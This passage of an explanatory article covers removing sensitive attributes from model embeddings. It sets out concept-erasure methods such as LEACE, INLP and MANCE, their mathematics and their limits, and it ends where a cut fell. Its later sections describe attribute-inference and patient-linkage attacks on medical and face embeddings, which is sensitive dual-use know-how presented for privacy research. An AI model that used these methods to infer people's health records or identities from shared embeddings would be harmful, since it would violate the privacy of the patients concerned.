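# Removing and searching for sensitive information in model representations

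## What representations record and how an edit can hide or expose it

A machine learning model first turns its input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a patient's record, into a list of numbers called a representation. Everything the model computes afterwards depends on that list. Representations usually contain more information than their makers intended, including facts about people such as sex, age, language or illness. Researchers have developed mathematical methods for removing one such fact from a representation while changing the rest as little as possible. Closely related methods instead compare representations by one chosen fact alone.

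Suppose a hospital wants outside researchers to build a detector for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, from its chest X-rays. It keeps the images and sends the researchers a list of numbers for each one. Some of the patients had a chest tube, a drain inserted through the chest wall, and the numbers reflect this. The researchers don't need to know about this past invasive treatment, so the hospital edits the lists before sharing them. He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this case with real radiographs in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Suppose someone else has unedited lists of the same kind and sorts them to put patients with chest tubes first. A radiologist might do this to find comparable cases, and an insurer might do it to find people with an expensive medical history. Both the hospital and the person sorting have to find where the numbers record the tube. Whether the edit protects anyone or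 the ranking harms anyone depends partly on the mathematics and partly on who is acting, on whose data and for what purpose.

### How a model makes an embedding

An embedding is a representation, in the form of a fixed-length list of numbers, that someone stores or shares for reuse, typically so that other programs can compare, search or classify the items it represents. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) uses three models that turn each chest X-ray into a list of 512 or 768 numbers, depending on the model. Reuse relies on how close one item's list is to the lists for other items, which the model learns during training.

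CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images and language, is a convenient example. It consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for texts, whose outputs have the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). Each training step compared every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, about a billion combinations. It then adjusted both networks to make their outputs more similar for the true pairs and less similar for all the others.

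Similarity here means cosine similarity. For two vectors (lists of numbers) u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. This one formula is enough to make a search engine. The operator embeds every item in a collection once and stores the results as an index. When a query arrives, the system embeds it too, computes its cosine with each stored vector and sorts. CLIP places texts and images in the same space, so the query can be a typed description and the results photographs.

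### Why attributes nobody asked for end up inside

This training doesn't restrict what the numbers record, so they can encode any feature that helps tell true pairs from false ones, even one nobody would have chosen. We use "attribute" to mean the property that someone wants to remove or search for, which is often one of these by-products.

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) describes how text embeddings come to reflect a text's source. Developers often fill a training batch from a single source, so the model is rarely trained to place texts from different sources near each other, and the sources end up in separate regions of the embedding space. If a political scientist embeds senators' tweets and summaries of congressional bills, then groups them by similarity, some groups will therefore be mostly tweets and others mostly bill summaries, regardless of topic.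 Language has the same effect. When Fan and colleagues embedded summaries of Swiss court cases in German and French, the direction along which the embeddings varied most separated the two languages almost perfectly.

Embeddings pick up traits of individual people in the same way. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) trained a classifier on sentence embeddings, using 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author. It told hundreds of authors apart 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods of style analysis, although the embedding model had not been trained to identify authors. They warned against assuming that an embedding is safe to share because it looks like a string of numbers. People also cannot reliably tell what an embedding contains by inspecting the original data. For example, chest X-ray embeddings encode patients' self-reported race, which clinicians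 cannot read from the image, according to earlier work cited by Askari and Golnari.

### Splitting a vector in two

If an embedding x = (0.8, 0.6) records the chest tube in its first number (positive for present, negative for absent) and everything else about the lungs in its second, it splits into (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6), which add up to x. Each part is a projection of x, the result of a linear operation that keeps what lies in some directions and drops the rest. The directions that record an attribute form its subspace, which for the chest tube is the first axis. If a subspace has several directions b₁ to bₖ, all of length one and at right angles to each other, the projection of a vector v onto it is (v · b₁)b₁ + … + (v · bₖ)bₖ, and subtracting this projection from v leaves the remainder.

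Concept erasure changes representations so that nobody can predict a chosen attribute from them, while changing as little else as possible. The fitted map that does this is called the eraser. In the example, the eraser keeps (0, 0.6), while an attribute-focused search, which ranks stored items by one attribute instead of by overall similarity, can keep (0.8, 0). With x as the query, this choice reverses the ranking of two stored images. The cosines are as follows.

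| Stored image | Whole vector | Tube axis removed | Tube axis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.6): tube, different lungs | 0.28 | −1 | 1 |
| (−0.8, 0.6): no tube, similar lungs | −0.28 | 1 | −1 |

In practice, searching for an attribute and removing it are less symmetrical. Practitioners have to estimate the axes of a real embedding from examples, and a rough estimate can be enough for a search. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) describes a method that needs only two reference photographs, one of a child and one of an elderly person. Subtracting the child's embedding from the elderly person's and scaling the result to length one gives an age axis, and projecting other faces onto that axis sorts them from young to old. *In PRAISE of Attributes* (2026) applies a similar idea to person re-identification, the matching of images of the same person. Its method builds a subspace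 from written attribute descriptions that suit the query, and compares images only by their coordinates in that subspace.

Erasing an attribute is harder than searching by it. Searching needs only one direction that ranks well enough, but erasing has to deal with every direction from which somebody might read the attribute. It also has to preserve other information, which is difficult because attributes overlap. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) reports a test in which 11 small linear maps, trained on top of fixed radiology embeddings, each yielded similarity by one clinical attribute. The test did not establish that the attributes occupy separate subspaces at right angles to one another, which the toy example assumes. *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (2026) supports that assumption better, because search by a chosen attribute improved greatly inside the kept subspace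 and became much worse in the remainder. But a classifier trained on the remainder might still recover the attribute, even though ranking fails there.

Erasing information can also improve search. Fan and colleagues used LEACE, an erasure method from 2023, to remove information about which language each Swiss summary was written in from the summaries' representations. This made it easier to use a summary in one language to find its counterpart in another.

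### Reading and measuring what is there

To find out whether an embedding contains an attribute, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that learns from representations whose attribute is known and then predicts the attribute for others. A linear probe adds up the embedding's numbers after giving each a weight, while a nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can also detect combinations of numbers. Radford and colleagues fitted a linear probe to CLIP's representations of faces from FairFace, a set of photographs labelled by race, gender and age. The probe matched the gender label for 96.5% of the faces labelled White and 97.7% of the rest, and it put 63 to 64% of faces in the right age bracket. A probe's success proves that the information is present, but its failure is weaker evidence that it is absent, because a stronger probe, or the same one with more examples, might succeed.

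Accuracy is misleading when an attribute is rare. In the X-ray collection that He and colleagues used, 1,423 of 19,237 images show a chest tube, so a program that always answers "no tube" is right about 93% of the time without having learned anything. Privacy studies therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the probe scores a random image with a tube higher than a random image without one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 however rare the attribute is, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

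Recall@1 and mean average precision measure search quality. When each query has one correct answer, recall@1 is the share of queries for which that answer ranks first. Mean average precision suits queries with several correct answers. For each query, average precision is found by taking the share of correct items among the results down to each correct item, then averaging those shares. If a query's two correct items appear at ranks 1 and 4, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. Mean average precision is the average of these scores over all queries.

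### Who is involved, and what dual use means

The data subject is the person the information is about, here the patient. The hospital is the custodian, which holds the original data and decides what to edit, index or release. A recipient gets edited embeddings for a stated purpose, such as training the pneumothorax detector, and a searcher runs queries against an index of embeddings. One organisation can have more than one of these roles. He and colleagues consider a participating hospital that knows from its own records which of its patients had a tube, trains a classifier on its patients' edited embeddings and applies it to everyone else's. That hospital is a recipient with a second, unauthorised purpose. In their threat model, they specify the access and aims of the custodian, the honest recipient and the attacker. The patient has no role in the model, which is realistic because patients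 seldom see their embeddings and can't easily notice an edit or a query.

Dual use means that the same technology can serve beneficial and harmful ends. An eraser that a custodian made to protect sensitive information can also be used to detect it in unedited data. Anyone who has the eraser and an original embedding can subtract the edited vector from the original to recover the part that the eraser removed. In the toy example, (0.8, 0.6) minus (0, 0.6) gives (0.8, 0), which contains the coordinate a searcher would sort by.

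Both removal and search can help or harm people. A hospital recalling a faulty model of chest tube needs the same ranking that an insurer should not have. In *SensitiveNets*, Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019) removed gender and ethnicity from face embeddings to protect privacy, and expected this to make decisions fairer. But erasing sex from embeddings also makes it harder for an auditor who has only those embeddings to check whether a detector misses more disease in women.

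Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, called many of its capabilities "omni-use in nature". Their example was reading text in images, which can be used to make scanned documents searchable, power screen readers or read licence plates. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) added that users can name their own categories in ordinary language without collecting training data. This allows niche uses for which no specialised model exists, some of which carry privacy or surveillance risks.

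### The first removals

Deleting an attribute by projection became widely known through word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation in these differences. They removed the projection onto this gender direction from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". (Benjamin Schmidt had independently proposed a simpler version in 2015.) Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 analogies for "she" and "he" stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it, while scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that much of the bias had survived. When an algorithm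 sorted the edited vectors of the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias into two groups, without gender labels, the groups matched the original bias with 92.5% accuracy, against 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the former bias of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25%. These were the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, so recovery would presumably be weaker for an average word. But recovery is possible for a general reason, which is that most words keep their old neighbours when one direction is removed. The edit moved "nurse" away from "she" but left it near "receptionist" and "caregiver". The gender direction was a good measure of the attribute but did not capture everywhere it was stored. Later erasers, including LEACE, were designed to remove all the information about an attribute that a linear predictor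 could use.

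## How to remove an attribute from a set of embeddings

Bolukbasi and colleagues picked their word pairs by hand, but newer erasers use labelled examples to learn what to remove. The custodian chooses the attribute, obtains labels for it, decides which class of predictors should be unable to recover it, fits the eraser and applies it to every embedding. The methods differ mainly in how they fit the eraser, but the earlier choices limit what any of them can achieve.

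### Attribute, labels and predictors

An eraser removes whatever its labels record, which may not be what the custodian wants to remove. For example, researchers often test erasers on DIAL, a collection of tweets with a "race" label that records whether a tweet is in African-American or Standard American English. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that this label is a proxy based on dialect, not the writers' self-reported race. An eraser fitted to it removes dialect and may leave other clues to race in place.

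The custodian needs attribute labels only for the sample used to fit the eraser, because most erasers, once fitted, take only the embedding as input. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, found that a relatively small labelled sample was enough for their method, so the custodian has to hold fewer people's sensitive attributes. But the sample should resemble the whole collection. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, skewed a sample of tweets from the DIAL dataset so that, for example, 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. The more they skewed the sample, the more information about sentiment they lost when they removed dialect.

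A guarantee that an attribute can't be recovered from embeddings has to specify which predictors it covers. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) defines an attribute as guarded against a family of predictors if the best predictor in that family does at most slightly better with the embedding than without it. Linear guardedness is the case where the family consists of all linear predictors. This can be enough if whoever holds the embeddings also controls the model that will use them and knows its last step is linear, but anyone who receives shared embeddings can train a nonlinear predictor on them.

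Once fitted, the same map has to be applied to every item, including items added later. Unlike editing a generator's weights, this changes only the stored vectors and not the model that produced them.

### Finding the directions to drop

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced hand-picked pairs with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute. For a two-valued attribute, the classifier's weights form a vector w, and its decision depends on an embedding x only through w · x. INLP projects every embedding onto the directions at right angles to w, which makes w · x zero for all items and the classifier useless. Because several directions usually carry part of the same information, INLP then trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats the process until no classifier beats guessing the majority class.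 The researchers tested INLP on GloVe word embeddings, using the 7,500 words with the strongest male associations and the 7,500 with the strongest female ones. Over 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%.

Mean projection removes an attribute in one step. It subtracts one group's average embedding from the other's and removes the resulting direction from every embedding, which makes the two averages equal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares it with 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings. The two methods achieved comparable linear guarding, and mean projection preserved more of the neighbours of randomly chosen words. INLP scored better on one test of biased word associations, but most of its effects came after it had achieved linear guarding, so the extra rounds probably weren't uncovering subtler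 traces of gender.

Spectral attribute removal (SAL), the method of Shao and colleagues, extends the idea to attributes with more than two values. It starts from the cross-covariance matrix, which records how strongly each number in the embedding varies with each value of the label. SAL factorises this matrix using the singular value decomposition, which gives directions ordered by how much they covary with the attribute, and removes the first k from the embeddings. On GloVe, a linear classifier still predicted the attribute with 100% accuracy after one direction was removed, but its accuracy fell to 50.2% after two were removed. Word similarity scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

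The two-valued attribute oddly needed two directions, probably because the vectors were not centred. With one label column per group and no centring, the strongest direction tends to capture what the two groups have in common, and the second captures the difference between them. Subtracting the overall average first should avoid using a direction on what the groups share.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set the problem up as a game. One player picks weights θ to predict the attribute from the projected embeddings, and the other picks a projection P that removes k dimensions and makes the prediction as bad as possible:

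min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(yₙ, θ · Pxₙ),

where yₙ is the label of item n. For linear regression they solved the game exactly, and the direction to remove is the covariance between embedding and label. For classifiers there is no such formula. The set of allowed projections is also awkward to search, since the average of two projections is usually not a projection. Their method, RLACE, adds these averages to the set and then lets the players take turns at small improvements. The analysis also exposed a weakness in INLP. Its first regression classifier generally points in a different direction from the covariance, so INLP can go on to remove more dimensions than it needs to.

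### Why LEACE makes the smallest edit

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, has an exact formula for classification too. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived it by first working out what linear guardedness requires of the data. Let X be the embedding and Z the label, 1 for patients with a chest tube and 0 for the rest. Let p be the share of patients with a tube, and μ₁ and μ₀ the average embeddings of patients with and without one. Writing E for an average over all patients, the covariance is

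Cov(X, Z) = E[XZ] − E[X]E[Z] = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Neither group is empty, so p(1 − p) is above zero, and the covariance vanishes exactly when the two group means are equal.

If the two groups have the same mean embedding μ, a linear predictor with a convex loss function can do no better than giving every patient the same score. The predictor gives each patient a score b + w · X, and the loss function penalises scores that fit the label badly. When the loss is convex, as the usual ones are, the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average score (Jensen's inequality). Both groups have the average score b + w · μ, so giving everyone that score would make the average loss no higher.

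The converse also holds. Suppose that no linear predictor beats a constant under logistic loss. The best constant assigns everyone the probability p. Moving the weights w slightly away from zero changes the average loss at the rate E[(p − Z)X] = −Cov(X, Z). If the covariance were not zero, a small step in its direction would lower the loss, so a linear predictor would beat the constant. Linear guardedness, equal group means and zero covariance are therefore equivalent.

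If an edit has the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix, the covariance after the edit is Pc, where c = Cov(X, Z). The edit therefore guards the attribute exactly when Pc = 0. Many matrices satisfy this, including the zero matrix, which maps every embedding to the same point. LEACE chooses the one with the smallest average squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖². The best b keeps the mean embedding unchanged, so P can be found using centred data.

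Whitening makes this easy. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of X, and let W = Σ^(−1/2), which transforms the data to have uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1. Let Y = WX be the whitened data, so that X = W⁻¹Y. The edited embedding PX is then AY, where A = PW⁻¹.

- The edit changes X by (A − W⁻¹)Y. Because the coordinates of Y are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average squared change is simply the sum of the squared entries of A − W⁻¹.
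- The condition Pc = 0 becomes A(Wc) = 0, which means that every row of A must be at right angles to Wc.
- Each row is now a separate problem: find the vector nearest to a given row of W⁻¹ that is at right angles to Wc. Subtracting the row's projection onto Wc gives it.

If Q is the matrix that projects onto Wc, then A = W⁻¹(I − Q), where I is the identity matrix, and so P = AW = I − W⁻¹QW. With the mean put back, the eraser is

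r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − E[X]).

LEACE centres and whitens the embedding, takes the part that correlates with the attribute, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from the original. For an attribute with several values, Q projects onto several directions, at most one fewer than the number of values. If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse. Other methods also build on the covariance condition. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses one scheme to describe both LEACE and SPLINCE, a variant that also preserves the covariance with a task label.

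### The formula with numbers

Suppose each embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1, so the covariance matrix is diag(4, 1). Half of the patients have a tube, so p(1 − p) = 0.25. If c = (0.4, 0.2), the group means differ by c / 0.25 = (1.6, 0.8).

Whitening halves the first number, so W = diag(0.5, 1) and Wc = (0.2, 0.2). The matrix Q that projects onto the direction of Wc has 0.5 in every entry. W⁻¹QW has the rows (0.5, 1) and (0.25, 0.5), and subtracting it from the identity gives the LEACE matrix, with rows (0.5, −1) and (−0.25, 0.5). Multiplying this matrix by the difference between the means gives (0.8 − 0.8, −0.4 + 0.4) = (0, 0).

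The table compares this with mean projection and with INLP, using least-squares regression as INLP's classifier. That classifier's weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹c, which is (0.1, 0.2).

| Eraser | Rows of the matrix | Difference left between group means | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (0.5, −1), (−0.25, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 2.5 |
| Mean projection | (0.2, −0.4), (−0.4, 0.8) | (0, 0) | 3.4 |
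| INLP, one round | (0.8, −0.4), (−0.4, 0.2) | (0.96, −0.48) | 1.6 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 5 |

Mean projection moves each embedding to the nearest point on a line, but LEACE can move embeddings less overall by choosing a different line. Its outputs lie along (2, −1), which preserves more of the first number, the one that varies most. An embedding at (2, 0), one standard deviation from the mean along the first axis, moves a squared distance of 1.25 under LEACE and 3.2 under mean projection. For an embedding at (0, 1), one standard deviation out along the second axis, the distances are 1.25 and 0.2. Adding the two cases gives the 2.5 and 3.4 in the table. Belrose and colleagues call the LEACE map an oblique projection because it moves points onto the line at a slant.

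One round of INLP moves the data onto the same line as LEACE, but at right angles to it, so the group means still differ. A second round removes that difference along with everything else. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so INLP doesn't remove everything, but the damage can still be large. Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds of INLP to remove part of speech (18 categories such as noun and verb) from the 768-dimensional representations of BERT, a language model. This removed 360 dimensions and still left the categories partly predictable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

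Whitening also matters in practice. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and measured how well it predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. They fitted each layer's eraser after editing the earlier layers, because editing one layer changes the input to the next. The score was 0.69 before the edit, 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after SAL, which does not adjust for correlations between features. Erasing random directions left the score at 0.69. Part of speech is central to predicting words, so some loss was inevitable, but much of the loss under SAL came from the method.

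### What linear guarding leaves behind

The equivalence above applies to predictors judged by a convex loss. He et al. note that a linear score can still rank people by the attribute when the group means are equal. Suppose that after an edit, some score is always 0 for patients without a tube, while for patients with one it is −1 in 75% of cases and 3 in the rest. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression on this score does no better than a constant prediction. Yet a random patient with a tube scores below a random patient without one 75% of the time, so treating lower scores as a sign of a tube gives an AUROC of 0.75.

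Nonlinear predictors recover much more than linear ones. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to reduce the linear classifier's accuracy on GloVe to 49.3%, but a small neural network trained on the same edited vectors identified the gender association of 85.0% of the words. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tested 13 language models and three attributes: a biography's gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. After LEACE, a neural network still beat always guessing the most common label by about 19 percentage points on average. Sycophancy was the exception, because linear erasers removed it.

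One remedy is to compute many nonlinear features of each embedding and apply a linear eraser to those. Shao and colleagues did this with a kernel version of SAL. This protects against predictors that are linear in the chosen features, but Akbari and colleagues point out that a predictor that combines the features nonlinearly can still recover the attribute.

### Nonlinear erasers and their price

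Density matching tries to make the groups' whole distributions equal, whereas LEACE makes only their averages equal. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, which searches for a projection that makes the two groups indistinguishable. It measures the gap between them with a similarity function that is close to 1 for neighbouring embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The gap is the sum of the average similarities within each group, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. With enough data, it reaches zero only if the two distributions coincide. The custodian decides how many dimensions to keep. LEOPARD works better when LEACE has first removed the linear part.

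One test of the method used Bias in Bios, a collection of 399,423 short biographies from the web, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 occupations. Before the edit, a nonlinear probe on BERT embeddings identified the gender in 99.4% of cases. Keeping 150 dimensions cut this to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from random guessing in that evaluation, while accuracy at predicting the occupation fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. On GloVe, gender accuracy fell from 100% to 51.8%, while the correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell only from 0.70 to 0.64. The method did less well on DIAL, where two older nonlinear methods removed more of the dialect information and kept more sentiment accuracy. A projection can only drop whole directions, so it loses a lot of other information when an attribute is spread over combinations of them.

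Obliviator (Akbari et al.) trains a neural network to edit the embeddings. It measures leakage with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between nonlinear functions of the embedding and functions of the label. This generalises the zero-covariance condition behind LEACE, and for suitable functions the sum is zero only when embedding and label are statistically independent. Training lowers the HSIC between the network's output and the attribute while keeping the HSIC between the output and the original embedding high. A second step selects features of the output that carry wanted information and have zero covariance with the attribute, and then both steps repeat. In the main tests on BERT embeddings, accuracy in predicting the attribute fell to chance with Obliviator, but only to 8 to 14 points above chance with the best earlier method.

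If the custodian knows which task the recipient will perform, Obliviator can use the task's labels to determine what to keep. On DIAL, this allowed it to remove dialect with almost no loss of task accuracy. The loss also depends on the model that made the embeddings. With task labels and embeddings from a DeepSeek language model, erasing gender from the biographies reduced occupation accuracy only slightly. The larger loss with BERT is therefore partly due to how BERT stores gender and occupation, and not just to the correlation between them in the world.

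Simai and colleagues train an encoder to turn an embedding x into an edited version, and a decoder to reconstruct x from the edited version and the true label. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between the edited version and the label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the edited version can leave out the attribute but must keep everything else. Given a different label, the decoder can also produce the embedding the item might have had with another value of the attribute.

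The results below are for removing gender from BERT embeddings of the Bias in Bios dataset, tested with nonlinear probes. The two papers use different probes, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
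| Density matching, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, no occupation labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Encoder-decoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE, which protects only against linear predictors, reduced occupation accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. The encoder-decoder reduces accuracy by about six points but provides much stronger protection.

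Simai and colleagues also prove that an encoder-decoder with perfect reconstruction and perfect independence removes everything a predictor could use to recover the attribute and keeps all other information. The proof assumes that the rest of the embedding's content is independent of the attribute, but gender and occupation, for example, are plainly not independent. In their simulations, small violations of this assumption did little harm. Training on a finite sample may also not achieve perfect reconstruction and independence, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this result for any particular fitted eraser.

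MANCE, a method from Avitan and colleagues, tries more directly to limit damage to other information. It assumes that natural embeddings fill only a small, curved part of the available space, and that edits do less harm if they stay inside it. The method trains a nonlinear probe to predict the attribute and computes the direction of movement that would weaken the prediction for each embedding. It then finds the nearest unedited embeddings and the directions in which they vary most, and moves the embedding only along those directions, by a small fraction of the distance to its neighbours. Every eight rounds, it trains a new probe to find what remains of the attribute.

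The strongest version of MANCE first applies LEACE and a second quick edit that reduces differences in how the two groups spread around their means. The researchers compared methods under a limit: an edit could lower accuracy on a related task, such as predicting occupation when erasing gender, by at most three points. With this version, the probe's accuracy was on average within 0.1 points of always guessing the majority group, across the 37 of 39 combinations of model and attribute in which the method stayed within the limit. With Obliviator, the probe remained about 4 points above the majority guess. With a version of MANCE that could move embeddings in any direction, it remained nearly 10 points above, which supports restricting the directions in which embeddings can move.

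These figures probably make the methods look somewhat better than they are. For every method that works in rounds, Avitan and colleagues reported the round with the least leakage on the test data, so they used the same data to choose the result and to score it. The "related task" also covers only the information they thought to check. MANCE took about eight minutes on a fast graphics processor, compared with a few seconds for LEACE. MANCE keeps the embedding's original number of dimensions, which Obliviator does not guarantee, so the edited vector still works in software built for the original.

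### How much perfect erasure must cost

Some of the price is unavoidable. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) bounds what an eraser can keep if its output contains no information about the attribute at all. Let R be the edited embedding, and let H(X|Z) be the uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains for someone who knows the label Z. The mutual information I(R; X) is the number of bits that R provides about X. Because the eraser computes R from X alone,

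I(R; X) = I(R; Z) + I(R; X|Z).

Perfect erasure makes I(R; Z) zero. The remaining information, I(R; X|Z), is at most H(X|Z), and it reaches that bound only if R and the label Z together determine X. Minimizing the encoder-decoder's reconstruction error pushes towards this condition.

The paper assumes that there are finitely many possible embeddings and attribute values, that there are more embeddings than values, and that each embedding has only one attribute value. Perfect erasure is always possible under these assumptions. Because the embedding determines the attribute, H(X|Z) equals H(X) − H(Z), so erasing an attribute that splits the data in half removes at least one bit of information.

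An eraser cannot always remove a one-bit attribute and keep all the other information. The paper gives a construction that does this when the groups' distributions are reorderings of each other. Suppose half of the patients have a tube, and their embedding is x₁ with probability 0.7 and x₂ with probability 0.3. For the other half, it is x₃ with probability 0.3 and x₄ with probability 0.7. An eraser can send x₁ and x₄ to one output and x₂ and x₃ to another. Both groups then produce the first output 70% of the time, so the output carries no information about the tube. The eraser has kept 0.88 of the original 1.88 bits, the most that the bound allows. If the probabilities did not match in this way, the eraser would have to assign some outputs at random, which would still erase the attribute perfectly but keep less information. The paper hypothesizes, but does not prove, that such matching is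 necessary for reaching the bound.

Even an eraser that reaches the bound may produce outputs that are useless to the recipient. Suppose x₁ and x₃ are the embeddings of patients with a collapsed lung. Each output then mixes equal numbers of patients with and without one, so a detector trained on the outputs can only guess. Other erasers could keep some of the information about collapsed lungs, but none could keep all of it, because in this example 70% of the patients with a tube have a collapsed lung and only 30% of the others do. A perfect detector's answers would therefore reveal something about who has a tube.

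Nobody knows the exact distribution of real embeddings, so the paper's method had to estimate it for GloVe and for text embeddings from OpenAI. It leaked less than the other erasers in the comparison, but the guarantee of zero leakage no longer applied. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear predictor without damaging the embeddings is computationally infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In their extreme example, an embedding contains the attribute in encrypted form, so a probe without the key would find nothing even though all the information is there.

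## Privacy: testing what can still be inferred from shared embeddings

Removing an attribute protects people only if nobody who receives the edited embeddings can infer it from them. The most likely attacker is a recipient who already knows the attribute for some of the people. In the chest X-ray case that He and colleagues studied, this is a participating hospital with its own patients' treatment records. The attacker can train a classifier on the known cases and apply it to everyone else, which is called attribute inference. This requires neither the eraser nor the original images, because the custodian edited the embeddings of the known cases in the same way as the rest.

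An attacker may not need many labels. Song and Raghunathan identified authors from 10 to 50 labeled sentences each. They kept the numbers low on purpose, since anyone with plenty of labels can train an ordinary classifier. They also recovered 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence from common sentence embeddings, and an attacker who can read those words may not need a classifier at all.

Embeddings of medical images carry similar risks. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, tested unedited embeddings from five public models on two collections of brain scans. They trained a classifier to predict recorded sex from some patients' embeddings, tested it on other patients, and averaged its accuracy for women and men, so that guessing would score 50%. With embeddings from the most revealing model, the accuracy was 90.9%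 in one collection and 95.5% in the other. In each test, the training scans came from the same collection as the test scans, which probably raised the accuracy.

The same researchers tested linkage, in which an attacker who has another scan of a patient, perhaps from a different clinic, tries to find that patient's embedding. With AnatCL, a model trained on brain anatomy, the closest match belonged to the right patient for 92% of scans in a collection of 150 people and 99% in one of 69. Random matching would succeed about 1% of the time. Yet the classifier was least accurate at identifying sex from AnatCL's embeddings (68% and 69%). It was 86% and 88.5% accurate with SAM-Med3D, a model trained to outline organs, which had the lowest linkage rates (14% and 78%). A custodian who has removed information about sex therefore still has to test for linkage.

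### Why a probe at chance proves so little

The easiest test of an eraser is to train a linear probe on the edited embeddings and check that it does no better than guessing. This result is guaranteed if the custodian runs the test on the data used to fit the eraser. LEACE makes the average embeddings of the two groups equal on those data, so a logistic regression trained on them gives everyone the same score, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. He and colleagues obtained this value with every model and in every run. This confirms that the software works, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could infer by studying some patients and targeting others.

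Tests by He and colleagues on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, show how much this check can miss. Each photograph has labels for 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing earrings. For each of the 85 pairs of attributes they analysed, they treated one attribute as the permitted task and the other as sensitive, then used LEACE to remove the sensitive one from the embeddings of four image models. On people whose photographs were not used to fit the eraser, a linear attacker reached an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model, while a small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903.

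The linear attacker's slight success comes from sampling error. An eraser removes the difference between the group averages in a sample, which is never quite the difference in the population. For embeddings with d dimensions and a sample of n people, of whom a share p has the attribute, He and colleagues estimate that the leftover difference has a squared length of about

(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p))

after whitening. The strength of the original signal does not matter, provided that it was large compared with the error. The chest X-ray embeddings have 768 dimensions, and each eraser in that experiment used about 11,000 images, 7.4% of them with a tube. The formula then gives about 1, which would allow a linear score to reach an AUROC of about 0.76 if it pointed exactly along the leftover difference. Real attackers do worse because they have to estimate that direction from their own data. Still,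 a rare attribute in a long vector calls for a large fitting sample.

### Information in the arrangement of the vectors

Fitting an eraser to the embeddings the custodian will release avoids this sampling error but creates another problem. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (Johansson, 2024) showed that projection can encode the attribute in the vectors' relative positions.

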